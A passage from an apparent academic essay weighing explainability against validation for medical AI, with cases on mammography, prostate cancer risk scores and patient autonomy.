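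Ghassemi and colleagues criticise explanations of single cases, but their criticism doesn't rule out using explanations to find faults. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers may use several rough approximations of a model to generate hypotheses, because they can test the hypotheses afterwards. The tumour-adipose feature was useful in this way even though nobody proved that the original network relied on it. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem only so far as it may undermine two aims: making models work in new settings and helping doctors and machines decide well together. These aims don't include discovery or accountability.

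On accountability, Babic and colleagues argue that a post hoc explanation can obscure the source of a mistake, particularly when a system has several opaque components. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, add that explainability should meet certain conditions before the law requires it, and that current methods often fail to meet them. Hatherley and colleagues suggest adding "institutional" explanations, which cover how the company designed the system, tried to avoid bias and worked with its intended users. If a hospital's model began missing cancers after a change of threshold, a record of who changed it would help more than a heat map in establishing who was responsible.

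Patients may also be owed an explanation even when a model is accurate. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque model ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can list the side effects and vouch for the model's accuracy, but cannot tell her why this option should work better than the others. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together.

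Durán and Jongsma reply that the threat to a patient's autonomy comes from having no choice, and that a model could offer several suitable treatments with their risks. They think the doctor has to explain what the options would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. This answers much of Holm's worry, because the woman probably wants to know how much each operation would lower her risk, and a heat map would not show that. But if the model recommends the larger operation for her when guidelines would not, she can reasonably ask what is different about her cancer, and the doctor would need an explanation to answer her.

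### Three cases

The Validation View is convincing in the simplest case, where a mammography system marks a lesion. A biopsy can settle whether the lesion is cancer, so explaining what the network detected would add little. An explanation is also a poor way to find a cancer the system missed. A trial can count both the unnecessary biopsies and, as MASAI did, the cancers that appear after a negative result.

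Durán notes that the events needed to validate an algorithm are sometimes too distant in time to observe, as when a man is given a ten-year risk of 8%. Old cohorts can show whether the score ranks men well, but those men had older treatments, so their risks may differ from those of men today. An explanation would not settle whether the figure is right, because knowing that the model responds to crowded glands does not show whether the risk is 8% or 16%. It could still reveal that the model relies on stain, which would be a reason to distrust the score.

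A hospital can also check such scores before the ten years are up. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, about 25 of 1,000 men given a ten-year risk of 8% should have the event within three years. If their true ten-year risk were 16%, about 51 would, a difference too large to blame on chance. The check is imperfect because deaths from prostate cancer often come late, but it tests the number the man was given. Until the hospital has such results, his doctor should present the 8% as an estimate from earlier patients.

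The hardest case for the Validation View is a patient whose known findings contradict the model's output. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 90%. Its output conflicts with the pathologist's findings in 60 of the 1,000, and it is wrong about 40 of those 60. A doctor who deferred to the model in these conflicts because of its overall accuracy would be wrong two-thirds of the time. Testers could discover this without explaining how the model works by measuring its accuracy separately in conflicts, but a rare combination of findings may occur in too few patients for this measurement.

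The doctor would then need to know at least whether the model had already taken the contradictory finding into account. Version 1.2 of ArteraAI Prostate receives a man's PSA level, so a low score despite a high PSA already reflects the PSA in some way. It does not receive his family history, so a doctor may have good reason to adjust the score for that. To check this, the doctor needs only a list of the model's inputs, which any company can publish.

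An explanation could also show how the model weighed the PSA. Cinà and colleagues describe a doctor who rejects a prediction because the explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. This is a good use of an explanation if the explanation is faithful, and it is easier with a blood test than with a pattern in the tissue. If the conflict involves the slide, the doctor can ask for a second pathologist's opinion, a new scan, or a check that the slide belongs to the right patient.
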